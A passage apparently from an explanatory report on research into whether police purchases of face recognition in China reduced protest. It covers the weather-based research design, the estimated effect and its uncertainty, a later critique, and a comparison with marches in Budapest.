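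### Police purchases and unrest in China

Evidence from China suggests that face recognition can reduce protest before a crowd has formed. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023; unrelated to the censorship software study of the same title) combined 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with records of what local governments bought from face-recognition companies.

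A simple comparison of places with and without the technology would mislead, because police buy more of it where there has been unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, a district below the level of a province, rose by one standard deviation, police purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. The places with the most face recognition could therefore also have the most protests, even if the technology reduced protests.

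The researchers dealt with this by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but which the police can't control. They estimated how likely unrest was from measures such as thunder, rain and visibility, and from whether unrest had occurred elsewhere in China that day. They then asked whether conditions that usually led to unrest did so less often where police had already bought more of the technology. Measured in standard deviations, their main result is:

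effect of such weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × A

Here A is how far a prefecture's earlier purchases were above the average. The effect of the weather is 0.92 in a prefecture with average purchases and 0.69 in one a standard deviation above the average, so the technology reduced the effect by about a quarter. The reduction was about half where police had bought both face recognition and high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone did not effectively suppress unrest.

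Purchases, unlike the weather, were not random, so a more capable local government might have both bought the technology and prevented protests in other ways. Beraja and colleagues checked this by looking at purchases from the same companies by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, and found no similar effect, which makes their explanation more plausible. The size of the effect is uncertain because the margin of error around the main estimate runs from almost nothing to about half. Their data also count reported events instead of participants, and can't show whether police used the software to find protesters or whether people stayed at home because they feared it.

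Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, point out that recorded dissent in China has kept rising despite surveillance, and cite the 2022 protests against covid restrictions. They acknowledge that there might have been even more protests without face recognition, so the rise doesn't contradict the earlier result. But it shows that the technology has not removed the reasons for protesting, such as unpaid wages and seized land.

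The Chinese and Hungarian findings are consistent if face recognition works mainly by keeping marches small. A few hundred marchers in a Chinese city have good reason to expect that police could find each of them. In Budapest, the city's support gave people reason to expect a large crowd before they decided to go, and the police would have had to punish an enormous number of marchers. The penalties also differ, and Hungarian marchers could appeal to courts and vote against the government the following spring.

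Carrozza and colleagues warn that once a state has connected face recognition to its identity databases, the system is hard to remove, even after the government that bought it leaves office. Hungary's new government has the two-thirds majority needed to change the constitution, so it faces fewer legal obstacles than most governments to limiting how its police can use face recognition.
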